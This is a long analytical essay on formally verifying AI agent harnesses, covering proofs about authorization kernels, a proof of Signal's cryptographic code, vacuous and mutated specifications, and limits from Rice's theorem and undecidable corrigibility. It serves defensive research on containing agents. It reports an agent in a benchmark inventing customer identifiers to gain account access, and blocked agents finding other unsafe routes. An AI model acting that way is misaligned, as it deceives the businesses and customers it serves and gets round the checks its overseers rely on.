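Dafny and similar verifiers depend on the correctness of a large, complicated automatic solver such as Z3. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) has the solver produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small verified program can check. This removed Z3 from the trusted base of Verus, a verifier for Rust, in the software the researchers evaluated. They think the weaker parts are now the specifications and the tools that protect them from tampering.

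### A proof with twelve cases

Dobrin and Chmiel built an authorization kernel at ARYA Labs that is one of the few agent components with a proof about code that its makers ship. This report's only evidence for that is the company's own account, published in June 2026. The kernel is a Rust program that runs separately from the agent and approves or refuses each action. It is supposed to fail closed, meaning the agent may not act if the kernel is unreachable or returns an error.

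Dobrin and Chmiel checked this property at two levels. They first used Z3 to prove a statement about a formal model of the gate in front of the agent's actions:

gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ) ⟹ allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ)

In words, the theorem is that if the operator has configured the gate to fail closed and the gate lets an action through, then the kernel has allowed the action and no communication error has occurred. They also confirmed that the gate can be configured to fail open, and concluded that the theorem is not vacuous. That does not quite follow, because a gate that refused every action when configured to fail closed would still satisfy the theorem and could still be configured to fail open.

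For the second level they used Kani on a function from the shipped code. The function belongs to a circuit breaker, a component that stops sending requests to a service after repeated failures. It takes three inputs:

- **The breaker's state.** Closed is normal operation, open follows a series of failures, and half-open is a trial period.
- **Whether the cooldown is over.** An open breaker refuses every call until then.
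- **Whether a trial call is already in progress.** A half-open breaker allows one at a time.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kani proved that a call can go ahead in at most eight of them and that the function refuses the other four. Dobrin and Chmiel also wrote an ordinary test that runs all twelve cases. For a function this small, the test establishes nearly as much as the proof.

The shipped program calls the verified function directly, so there is no separate description of that decision to fall out of date, which Dobrin and Chmiel rightly claim as an advantage. But the function decides only whether a call to the kernel may go ahead. If the invoice agent asked to pay a stranger, a closed breaker would pass the request on, and the kernel's policy code would have to refuse it. ARYA Labs has tested the policy code and the code that signs and checks approvals, but has not proved either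 correct.

Other code computes the function's inputs from a clock and the state of a lock. If a programmer confused seconds with milliseconds there, the breaker might treat a 30-second cooldown as over after 30 milliseconds, and all four Kani proofs would still succeed. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge a related question, whether an overloaded system still gives the function accurate information about whether the kernel is reachable. The Kani proofs also don't cover the operator's kill switch, since none of the three inputs records whether the operator has used it.

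Replaying requests gave the most informative evidence about the rest of the kernel. ARYA Labs first wrote the kernel in Python. Before switching to Rust, the developers ran 1,000 generated requests through both versions, and the signed results matched byte for byte, apart from four fields such as the time of issue. After deployment, they began replaying a full set of test requests every day against the live Rust program and the Python service that holds its policies. The first run found nine differences that an earlier, sampled check had missed, including differences in the handling of malformed requests, the order of checks and the decisions themselves. The developers sorted the causes into faults in request handling, outdated tests and bugs in the Rust version. The Kani proof could not have found a mishandled request, because the verified function never receives one.

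### The Signal proof

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its researchers had used AI agents to verify the cryptographic code of Signal, whose protocol also protects messages in WhatsApp and Google Messages. The target was libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, compiled for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture.

Researchers and language models first translated Signal's security goals into mathematical specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents defined in Lean how AArch64 instructions, memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million more to connect that reasoning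 to the individual instructions in the binary. Finally, agents audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to examine. The project took four weeks.

Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. Those lines are 0.4% of the total, but about three times the length of seL4's original C code.

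The proof covers how two people agree on a shared key and how their devices keep replacing it. It shows that messages stay confidential, that each person is talking to the right partner, and that certain protections survive when a device is temporarily compromised. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. They also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that each altered version was insecure. The specifications were therefore strict enough to exclude at least those two bugs.

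Tom's Hardware overstates the proof by calling it complete. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* explains that the researchers assumed some of the underlying cryptographic functions are secure and did not verify the code for those functions. The proof also leaves out group chats and the rest of the Signal app, so it would not rule out an app that secretly copied messages before encrypting them.

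DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri say that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this before, by any method. Parts of Signal's code already had proofs, however. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes proofs for the core of one new component that are rerun whenever developers change the component. DeepMind's result covers far more code, but a proof about a binary applies only to that build, and Signal will keep releasing new ones.

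The design needs checking as well as the code. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) analyses the mechanism that replaces Signal's keys, including when messages arrive out of order, and reports attacks, fixes and security proofs.

### Cheaper proofs, and why a harness is still hard

Four weeks is remarkably short for a proof of this size, but it does not show what the proof cost. Google declined to give a figure, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The four weeks also exclude earlier verification work on Signal that gave the team a head start, and they can't be compared directly with the "twenty years" that Tom's Hardware gives for seL4, which appears to mean 20 person-years rather than calendar time.

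Other projects also show that writing proofs now takes less labour. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports moving CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks with coding agents, although the original proof had already solved the hard problems. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes an AI-assisted proof about a program checker and estimates that the work would have taken five to six months without AI. The DeepMind researchers say most of their own effort went into specifications.

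An agent harness is therefore harder to verify than its size suggests. Signal has published its protocol in detail, and cryptographers have spent years defining what security means for such a protocol. No comparable definition exists for handling a company's invoices properly. A harness's environment is also harder to describe. Libsignal mainly transforms the data that an app passes to it, while a harness waits for remote servers, runs several tools at once and starts other programs. A proof about its effects needs a formal description of each of these, and the vendor cannot inspect a bank's server to write one.

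Many harnesses are also written in Python or JavaScript. The processor executes an interpreter, so a binary proof would have to cover the interpreter as well as the harness. Python's standard interpreter alone has hundreds of thousands of lines of C. A harness also changes whenever somebody adds a tool. Well-organised proofs reduce the work each change requires, and in SafeJIT an edit to one function mostly means rechecking that function's proof. But a new tool may also need a new specification.

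The vendor could reduce the amount of code that needs to be verified by moving the supplier list, the spending total and the bank credentials into a separate Rust program of a few hundred lines that only handles payment requests. Verifying its source code, or even its binary, looks feasible with current tools. The rest of the harness could then stay unverified without putting the cap at risk, as long as no other program on the company's systems can send a payment.

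## How can one tell whether the specification says what was meant?

A vendor could verify a small payment program down to its machine instructions and still have proved the wrong theorem. Suppose the theorem is that the invoice agent makes no payment after it halts:

`[] (halted -> [] !pay)`

where `!` means "not". A harness that never halts satisfies this formula, because the situation that the formula restricts never arises. Verification specialists call such a property vacuous. The bookkeeper could press stop all afternoon while the agent went on paying, and no run would violate the formula.

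Adding the liveness formula `[] (pressed -> <> halted)` rules out that harness, but still allows any number of payments between the press and the halt. It is better to count from the press. The bookkeeper controls the button, whereas the harness itself sets `halted`, and may set it wrongly, much as a utility term can score a faked status message. With the ten-second lease and 30-second tool timeout, all tool activity ends within 40.1 seconds of the press, so the vendor could give UPPAAL this query, in which the clock `x` starts at the press:

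`A[] (pressed and Tool.Paying) imply x <= 41`

A harness that doesn't respond to the button now fails the check if it can still make payments 42 seconds after someone presses it. The company also needs the liveness formula, because a deadlocked harness makes no payments and so would pass this check.

A cap on each payment fails differently. "No payment exceeds $1,000" is true of an agent that pays forty forged invoices of $950, or $38,000 in all. The session total in the Dafny example catches this, but only until the harness restarts and `spent` returns to zero. If a malformed message can crash the harness, every crash frees another $10,000. A limit per calendar day survives restarts but permits $10,000 just before midnight and $10,000 just after. What the company wants is probably this:

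at every time t, the payments sent in the 24 hours up to t total at most $10,000

To enforce it, the harness has to record the time and amount of each payment in a ledger that survives restarts.

### The Wi-Fi proof that missed an attack

Errors of this kind also survive in widely used software. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a session key. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to attack this handshake, which was 14 years old and had a security proof. On 16 October 2017, Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* raised the question of how the attack, called KRACK, was possible despite the proof.

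The phone gives each packet a number and encrypts the packet using the session key and that number. This is safe only if the phone never uses the same number twice with the same key. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message of the handshake. If the access point receives no reply, it resends that message, and a vulnerable phone then reinstalls the key and restarts its numbering. An attacker can cause this by blocking the reply.

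Two packets p₁ and p₂ with the same number are then combined with the same secret sequence of bits k. The attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ is addition of bits without carrying. Combining the two cancels k:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can therefore read the other, without ever learning the key.

According to slides that Vanhoef (2017) presented to the Wi-Fi Alliance, the theorem dates from 2005 and establishes that the negotiated key is secret. It is still true, but it does not limit how often the phone may install that key. The encryption protocol had its own proof, but nobody had proved that key negotiation and encryption were secure together. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* likewise notes that only parts of the overall protocol had been verified. Researchers later built a formal model in which the attacker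 can exploit repeated packet numbers, and the attack appeared in it when countermeasures were left out.

The invoice agent could have the same gap. The vendor might prove that no stranger can read the bank password, but that proof wouldn't rule out a stranger making the payment tool send a request twice, which doesn't require the password.

### Testing the specification

A vacuity check looks for properties that hold trivially, for example because their condition never occurs. It can do this by replacing the formula's conclusion with something impossible. If `[] (halted -> false)` also holds, the harness never halts and the original formula is vacuous. For a sound harness, SPIN should reject the altered formula and give a counterexample in which the agent does halt. The bookkeeper can read that run to check whether it looks right. This check would not have exposed KRACK, because phones did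 negotiate secret keys, so the property was not vacuous.

A mutation check alters the system on purpose and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not restrict whatever changed. Google DeepMind's researchers did this when they put two old bugs back into Signal's code. Working through the Dafny payment step by hand gives these results:

| Change to the harness | Does the proof still succeed? | Reason |
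|---|---|---|
| Check `x <= cap` instead of `spent + x <= cap` | No | The specification limits the total |
| Pay a different listed supplier from the one requested | Yes | Nothing ties the payment to the request |
| Pay a listed supplier, within the cap, when the language model only asked to read mail | Yes | Nothing ties the payment to the request |
| Add the payee to `approved`, then pay him | Yes, if the list can change | `approved` means the list after the step |
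| Refuse every payment | Yes | Nothing requires the harness to pay |

The vendor could add three lines to catch the four changes that survived:

```
  ensures e.Paid? <==> a.Pay? && a.payee in old(approved)
                       && old(spent) + a.amount <= old(cap)
  ensures e.Paid? ==> e == Paid(a.payee, a.account, a.amount)
  ensures approved == old(approved) && cap == old(cap)
```

The symbol `<==>` means "exactly when", and `old` refers to the value before the step. Some surviving mutations are harmless, such as a change to the wording of a log entry, so a person still has to judge each one.

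Examples of runs test the specification from the other side. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies checks on an agent's actions before they run, points out that a verifier that refuses everything is "trivially safe but useless". It therefore measures both how many actions a verifier correctly admits and how often the admitted ones silently fail. The bookkeeper could write down a few cases before anyone writes a formula:

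- The agent has paid out $7,200, and a listed supplier sends a genuine bill for $2,500. The harness should pay.
- The same invoice arrives again the next day. The harness should refuse.
- An invoice names a listed supplier but gives a new account number. The harness should refuse.

The strengthened specification gets the first case right and the other two wrong. It now requires a payment to the stranger's account, which the original lines only permitted, because the payee is on the list and the total is within the cap. A mutation check is unlikely to reveal this mistake, because the harness and the specification now both contain it.

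Independent review can find such shared mistakes if the reviewer starts from the company's needs rather than the code. For example, someone who has seen only the formulas could restate them in plain English, and the bookkeeper could compare the result with what she wanted. But reviewers can miss the same things as the people who wrote the specification. The Wi-Fi handshake, for instance, was public for 14 years before anyone found the attack.

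### What happens when language models write specifications

Several companies are building AI systems to prove software correct, but as Metz reports in the New York Times, someone must first specify how the software should behave. Language models can write the specification too, but a model that has read the code may simply describe what the code does, and a specification copied from faulty code cannot expose the fault.

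Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this in the pipeline that produced the PocketFlow proof. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the harness's interface and a template for the property, but not the code. The pipeline then locks the property, so a later step that does read the code cannot weaken it. They call this an information barrier and express it as

MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

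P is the property, I the code, R the interface description and template, and θ the language model's weights. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that someone who already knows R and θ learns nothing more about the code from the property. But R partly comes from the code, because an earlier step reads the code to describe the interface. The language model may also have learned PocketFlow's code in training, since the project is public.

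The specification must also pass three tests, or gates:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline removes almost everything from the invariant and empties the proofs of the supporting lemmas. Verification must then fail. If it succeeds, the theorem demands too little.
- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and verification must again fail.

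Of the last two, one adapts a 2001 vacuity check for model checkers, and the other adapts IronSpec, a mutation method from 2024. Both change only the proof file and leave the main theorem unchanged.

One specification passed every gate although one of its safety clauses was vacuous. It described an agent that answers questions by retrieving documents. The agent's code checks that each document it reads is in `allowed_docs` before adding it to a list called `docs_read`. The template had neither field, and its nearest equivalents were `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

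For comparison, Moon and Varshney switched off the information barrier in this run. The language model distinguished documents from tools, so it wrote a formal model in which `tool_calls` stayed empty. The safety clause requires every entry in `tool_calls` to be on the allowed list, so it was true because there were no entries to check. Nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent could read.

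The gates did not detect this because they test the proof as a whole, and other parts of the proof depended on the invariant. Moon and Varshney conclude that each safety clause needs a separate check that the agent can reach a state in which the clause has something to restrict. For the invoice agent, this means finding a run in which the ledger contains a payment.

With the barrier on, the language model could not see `docs_read`, so it treated reading a document as a tool call. The clause therefore restricted reading, though a reviewer would have to know that "tool" meant "document". This result favours the barrier, but the experiment was small.

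### From English to a formal language

Most companies would start from requirements in ordinary language. The bookkeeper might write, "Ask me before paying a new supplier more than $500." "New" could mean that the supplier joined the list last week or that the company has never paid it. The $500 could apply to a single payment or to the total paid to the supplier. Each reading gives a different formula, and a verifier would accept any of them as the specification.

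Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verifying agents. They cite *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, and a conventional program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

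GPT-4o scored 24.8% with no task-specific training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on problems like the benchmark's. Zuo and colleagues marked each translation by converting it and its reference version into graphs, adding every fact that the goal implied, and checking whether the graphs matched. Two translations that look different can therefore both count as correct.

Checking only whether a planner could solve GPT-4o's translations would have missed most of the errors. A planner could solve 94.4% of them, but about 70% of all the translations described a solvable problem that was not the one in the text. The vendor faces the same risk if it treats Dafny's acceptance of a proof as evidence that the specification is right.

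The benchmark is weaker evidence about safety rules for today's agents. It covers only three simple domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms and paint floor tiles. Many errors came from language models declaring types of object that the domain did not use, and scores rose when the researchers ignored these declarations. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Dantas and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which GPT-5 classified whether plans met their requirements and scored 96.3% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But that study did not establish whether the formal models GPT-5 wrote were correct.

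Some systems try to resolve ambiguity before they produce a formula. NL2Spec, for instance, asks the user when a requirement is unclear. According to Dantas and colleagues, this reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### The verifier tax

Even a correctly translated rule can fail to achieve its purpose if it applies to only one action at a time. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The tasks come with rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. In one version of the system, a verifier checked each proposed action against the rules. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, rather than ordinary code.

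This is the study behind Dantas and colleagues' warning that blocked agents find other unsafe routes. The verifier's 94.1% interception rate was for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, and safe, correct completion stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language model, system and domain. Dantas and colleagues list this as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. The study's own results do not support that claim:

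| Language model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Agents almost never completed tasks safely, with or without the verifier, and adding it did not lower the rate of safe completion in any row of the table. But agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier, which is the "tax" that Sah and colleagues measured.

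The main cause of unsafe success was invented data. In one task a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop gave it access to an account. No verifier was running, so the agent did not invent the details to get round a block. An auditing script found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. This is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94.1% of forbidden actions, unless the verifier failed to recognise most of the invented identifiers or the script also counted actions that the verifier had blocked.

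A rule such as "look up the customer before changing an order" does not prevent this, because looking up John Doe satisfies it. The rule restricts the order of the calls but not where their contents come from. Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code should reject any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result. The invoice agent's harness could refuse a payment unless the invoice number appears in a message the mail tool returned. Like the 24-hour total, this rule depends on the history of the run. It would block payment of an invoice the language model invented, but it would not catch a forged invoice sent by a stranger.

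An agent whose action is blocked must also decide what to do next. GPT-OSS-20B completed about a fifth of the airline tasks in which an action was blocked. Agent-C, a system that Dantas and colleagues review, steers the language model towards a permitted tool call as it generates text. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C's results come from different experiments with a much stronger language model, but they suggest that enforcement need not make an agent less useful.

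### How much confidence the evidence deserves

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims in this field using GRADE, a scale developed for medical evidence. Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of four possible weaknesses: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims ended at Moderate and seven at Very Low, the bottom of the scale. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, so a stricter reader would lower both Moderate ratings to Low.

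The translation figures and the verifier tax are both rated Very Low because each comes from one study with limitations, in a narrow setting. The rating means that larger and more varied studies would probably give substantially different numbers. For the verifier tax, Dantas and colleagues found two other benchmarks with a similar gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety rule. However, that benchmark did not block any actions, so it cannot show whether blocking makes agents less likely to finish safely.

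## Which safety questions lie beyond any such proof?

Some safety claims cannot be proved however carefully a vendor writes the specification, for two reasons. Logic rules out certain kinds of checking altogether, and much of what people want from an AI agent, such as that it never deceives them, has no agreed formal definition. The logical limit is better known, but it matters less for the invoice agent than its reputation suggests.

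### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. "Never pays a stranger" is such a property if payments count as part of the program's output. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how the program is written, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

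The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Now suppose a vendor had a perfect checker for payments to strangers. Someone could take any program P and input w and write this agent:

```
run P on w, with no access to the bank
pay a stranger
```

The agent reaches its second line only if program P halts on input w. We could therefore use the perfect checker's verdict on the agent to decide whether P halts on w. No procedure can decide this for every P and w, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

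A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because a single gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

Developers can still verify particular programs, because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that handles every program. Dafny can verify the payment rule because its author wrote it around a simple invariant. If a developer submits a harness whose safety depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, the verifier will fail, but the developer can write a simpler harness. Advocates of provably safe AI infrastructure answer the halting-problem objection the same way, saying that they intend to design systems that people can verify and so don't need to verify arbitrary ones.

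### Agents that an attacker has rewritten

However, the designer does not always choose the program. Nayebi's utility terms protect people only while the agent keeps them, and he also considers an agent that an attacker has modified. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses the same method, with an agent that misbehaves if and only if some program P halts. He also shows that the problem remains undecidable even if the checker can consult existing schemes in which AI systems help people oversee other AI systems.

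The question becomes decidable if the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and the agent has finitely many options at each step, because the checker can try every sequence of options. In his proposition, Nayebi makes the much stronger claim that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, and that the agent's owner can prove the answer without disclosing the agent's weights.

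As stated, the claim about speed looks too strong. Suppose the agent guesses 100 bits at random and pays a stranger only if they solve a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle has one solution, the chance of a payment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and no feasible number of trial runs would reveal it. The chance is zero only if the puzzle has no solution. A procedure that could always tell these cases apart quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems known as NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Trial runs can show that violations are probably rare. After a million clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million.

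Nobody can always predict whether a modified agent will try to pay a stranger, but the company doesn't need to, because the harness can refuse the payment when the agent requests it. A containment proof holds wherever the requests come from, so it covers a rewritten agent as well as the original, provided that the attacker cannot rewrite the harness too.

### The claim that verifiably safe general AI is impossible

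In the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much broader argument that no system can be both general and lastingly certified as safe. The argument depends heavily on his definitions. He defines a general AI as one that can compute anything that any computer can and can rewrite itself without restriction. He requires a satisfactory verifier to make no mistakes, approve every safe system and do so quickly.

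Under these definitions, the result for systems that do not change is largely Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his figure, too many to examine. He then cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide every such property across all finite systems. But a vendor has to verify only one harness on one kind of machine, and it can often use induction to prove a result for any number of suppliers or messages.

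In his argument about self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita treats a modification as a rule that turns each program into another. He proves that if a rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the rule changes that program's safety status. He concludes that even someone who knows the current version is safe cannot decide whether the next one will be. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he calls narrow.

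That conclusion does not follow, as his own example shows. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, but the modified program can answer at most one input. "Unsafe" is therefore always the correct answer about the next version. It is undecidable whether the original was safe, but the conclusion assumes this is known.

A guarantee can also last while the agent's behaviour keeps changing. The vendor could retrain the invoice agent's language model every night, changing its behaviour each time, and the proof about the supplier list would still hold. The agent could even propose changes to its harness, if a small fixed program installed only those that came with a valid proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both kinds of arrangement and calls them sacrifices, because a harness takes some decisions away from the AI and requiring proofs blocks some harmless changes.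 He is right about these drawbacks, but he also acknowledges that his theorem does not apply when the permitted modifications cannot break the property. His impossibility result therefore does not cover a system whose actions are confined by a fixed, verified harness.

His case against testing is stronger. A system can behave perfectly on the finitely many inputs a verifier tests and badly on the rest. He then claims that every verifier that finishes must rely on such tests, which is wrong, since Dafny analyses the code instead of sampling its behaviour. He also argues that using one general AI to supervise another leaves the top supervisor unverified. This is a fair warning about overseers that are language models, but a payment checker of a few hundred lines does not need an AI to supervise it.

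### Deception, manipulation and the physical world

The Dafny harness records a reply as `Replied(text)` and places no condition on the text. A proof that the agent never deceives the bookkeeper would need such a condition. Nayebi's definition of truthfulness applies to an agent that uses a small formal language, in which every sentence has a defined set of situations that make it true. The bookkeeper reads English, where "The goods have arrived" might mean all the goods or most of them, and might or might not imply that they are undamaged.

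Even a true sentence can deceive. The agent might write, "Northgate's invoice matches the purchase order," and leave out that the invoice gives a new account number. Whether this is deception depends on what the bookkeeper will believe and, on many accounts, on what the agent was trying to achieve, and the harness records neither. Manipulation raises the same difficulty, since a reminder that a bill is overdue may inform one reader and frighten another into paying without checking.

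The vendor can instead prove what the approval screen shows. The harness could build the screen itself, filling in the payee, amount and account number from the request it is about to carry out and marking any difference from the company's records in red. A proof could then guarantee that the screen shows the bookkeeper these facts, but not that she will give them more weight than a persuasive message from the agent.

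Another reason effects outside the company are hard to verify is that a formula can refer only to things in the formal model. For example, an agent might send a supplier's website a series of ordinary requests that together trigger an undiscovered bug, deleting the supplier's orders. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of the supplier's server that included faults nobody knows about.

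Safety is even harder to prove in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

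Defenders reply that the proposal concerns narrower properties, such as a machine being provably unable to make certain pathogens. That is a reasonable goal for the machine's control software. The vendor could prove that the software refuses every sequence on a list of forbidden ones, much as the invoice harness refuses unlisted suppliers. But the proof would not show that every sequence missing from the list is harmless.

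The two sides also disagree about whether known physics is enough for a proof about harm to people. Critics argue that people cannot calculate what the laws of physics imply for a human body, or measure a body precisely enough to start the calculation. They have the better argument, because a proof about harm needs that calculation and not just the laws. Advocates of proof point out that the known laws cover practically everything in ordinary life, and that engineers already derive dependable simplified descriptions of fluids, structures and circuits. Those descriptions can support a proof about a bridge or a motor, within the conditions in which they have been tested.

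### Why proofs about neural networks stay small

If the harness cannot judge what a message means, the vendor might hope to verify the language model that wrote it. Researchers do prove things about neural networks, but the usual properties are narrow. Imagine a small network that scores invoices for fraud from a few numbers, such as the amount and the age of the account. A typical property is robustness, which says that small changes to the input do not change the verdict:

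for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each i, verdict(x′) = verdict(x)

Here x is one particular invoice and ε is the size of the permitted change. The property can hold even if the verdict on x is wrong.

Even this is expensive to check. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. If the permitted changes could switch 300 units either way, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead, but ranges lose information. Take two units and an input x between −1 and 1:

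a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output = a + b

The output never exceeds 1, because a and b cannot both be positive. A method that uses only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1 gives an upper bound of 2. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the calculated range is too wide to rule out anything of interest. The tool can recover precision by analyzing the on and off cases separately, but the number of combinations grows again.

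Hatfield-Dodds says that even a network with a few billion parameters, which is small for a language model, is wildly larger than verification tools can usefully handle. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and the limit varies with the network's design and the property being verified. A proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers still holds for the actual network if its margin is larger than the rounding error, but someone has to establish how large that error can be. Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he calls such proofs irrelevant to the actual network.

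The invoice agent also has no obvious property to prove. Changing a single digit of an account number should change what the agent does, while rewording the whole e-mail without changing its meaning should not. A verifier cannot search the set of all messages with the same meaning. BEAVER's bounds avoid this difficulty only by holding the prompt fixed.

### Bounding a probability instead

A harness sometimes has to rely on a component that makes mistakes, such as a detector for confidential data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the resulting risk. The harness compares this limit with a threshold before each action.

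In one example, an agent tries to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message is confidential and a 25% chance that the second is. A harness that checks each message separately against a 50% threshold allows both. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%, so the harness should block the text.

Their second example shows why it is dangerous to assume that errors are independent. An agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to another company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

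0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But redaction may fail precisely when A is sensitive, and B may be sensitive only when the redaction of A works. The two problems then never occur together, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A harness that blocks anything at 30% or above would allow the transfer on the first calculation and refuse it on the second. The same error is clearer when the redaction tool is run twice. If the two runs failed independently, the failure rate would fall from 10% to 1%, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

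Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore look for the worst combination of events consistent with the stated probabilities. An exact search covers 2ⁿ combinations for n yes-or-no facts, or more than a billion for 30 facts. Their faster method tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, or 496 numbers in that case. They prove that this approximation never underestimates the exact worst-case risk, though it may cause the harness to block some harmless actions.

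The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the input probabilities. An engineer can estimate a tool's failure rate by testing it. If a redaction tool succeeds in all 300 trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, but only on data like the test data. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence how often tools fail, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues treat justifying that assumption as out of scope. The assumption may be sound for a tool that redacts the company's own records, but it is much less plausible for a detector that reads incoming mail, because a stranger can try hundreds of wordings on a similar detector and send the one that gets through.

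Small risks also add up. If the harness allows a 1% risk of a leak on each of 100 replies, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% when the failures are independent, and could reach 100% when they are not. The company would need to limit the total risk, much as it needed to cap total payments.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend guarantees of this kind from a harness to an AI's effects on the world. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts. A world model formally describes the AI's surroundings and predicts the effects of its actions. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the invoice agent, the world model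 would have to cover the bank, the suppliers and the bookkeeper as well as the harness.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer that researchers spend the time directly on what could go wrong and why. The objection is serious, but moving the problem can be useful because an engineer can test a written assumption, such as that the bank never processes a request twice. The benefit shrinks as the world model grows, since nobody could check a description of an entire economy line by line.

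Other critics point out that a proof about a physical machine or an online service does not show that the machine or service in use is the one the proof describes. For example, a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell which program is answering.

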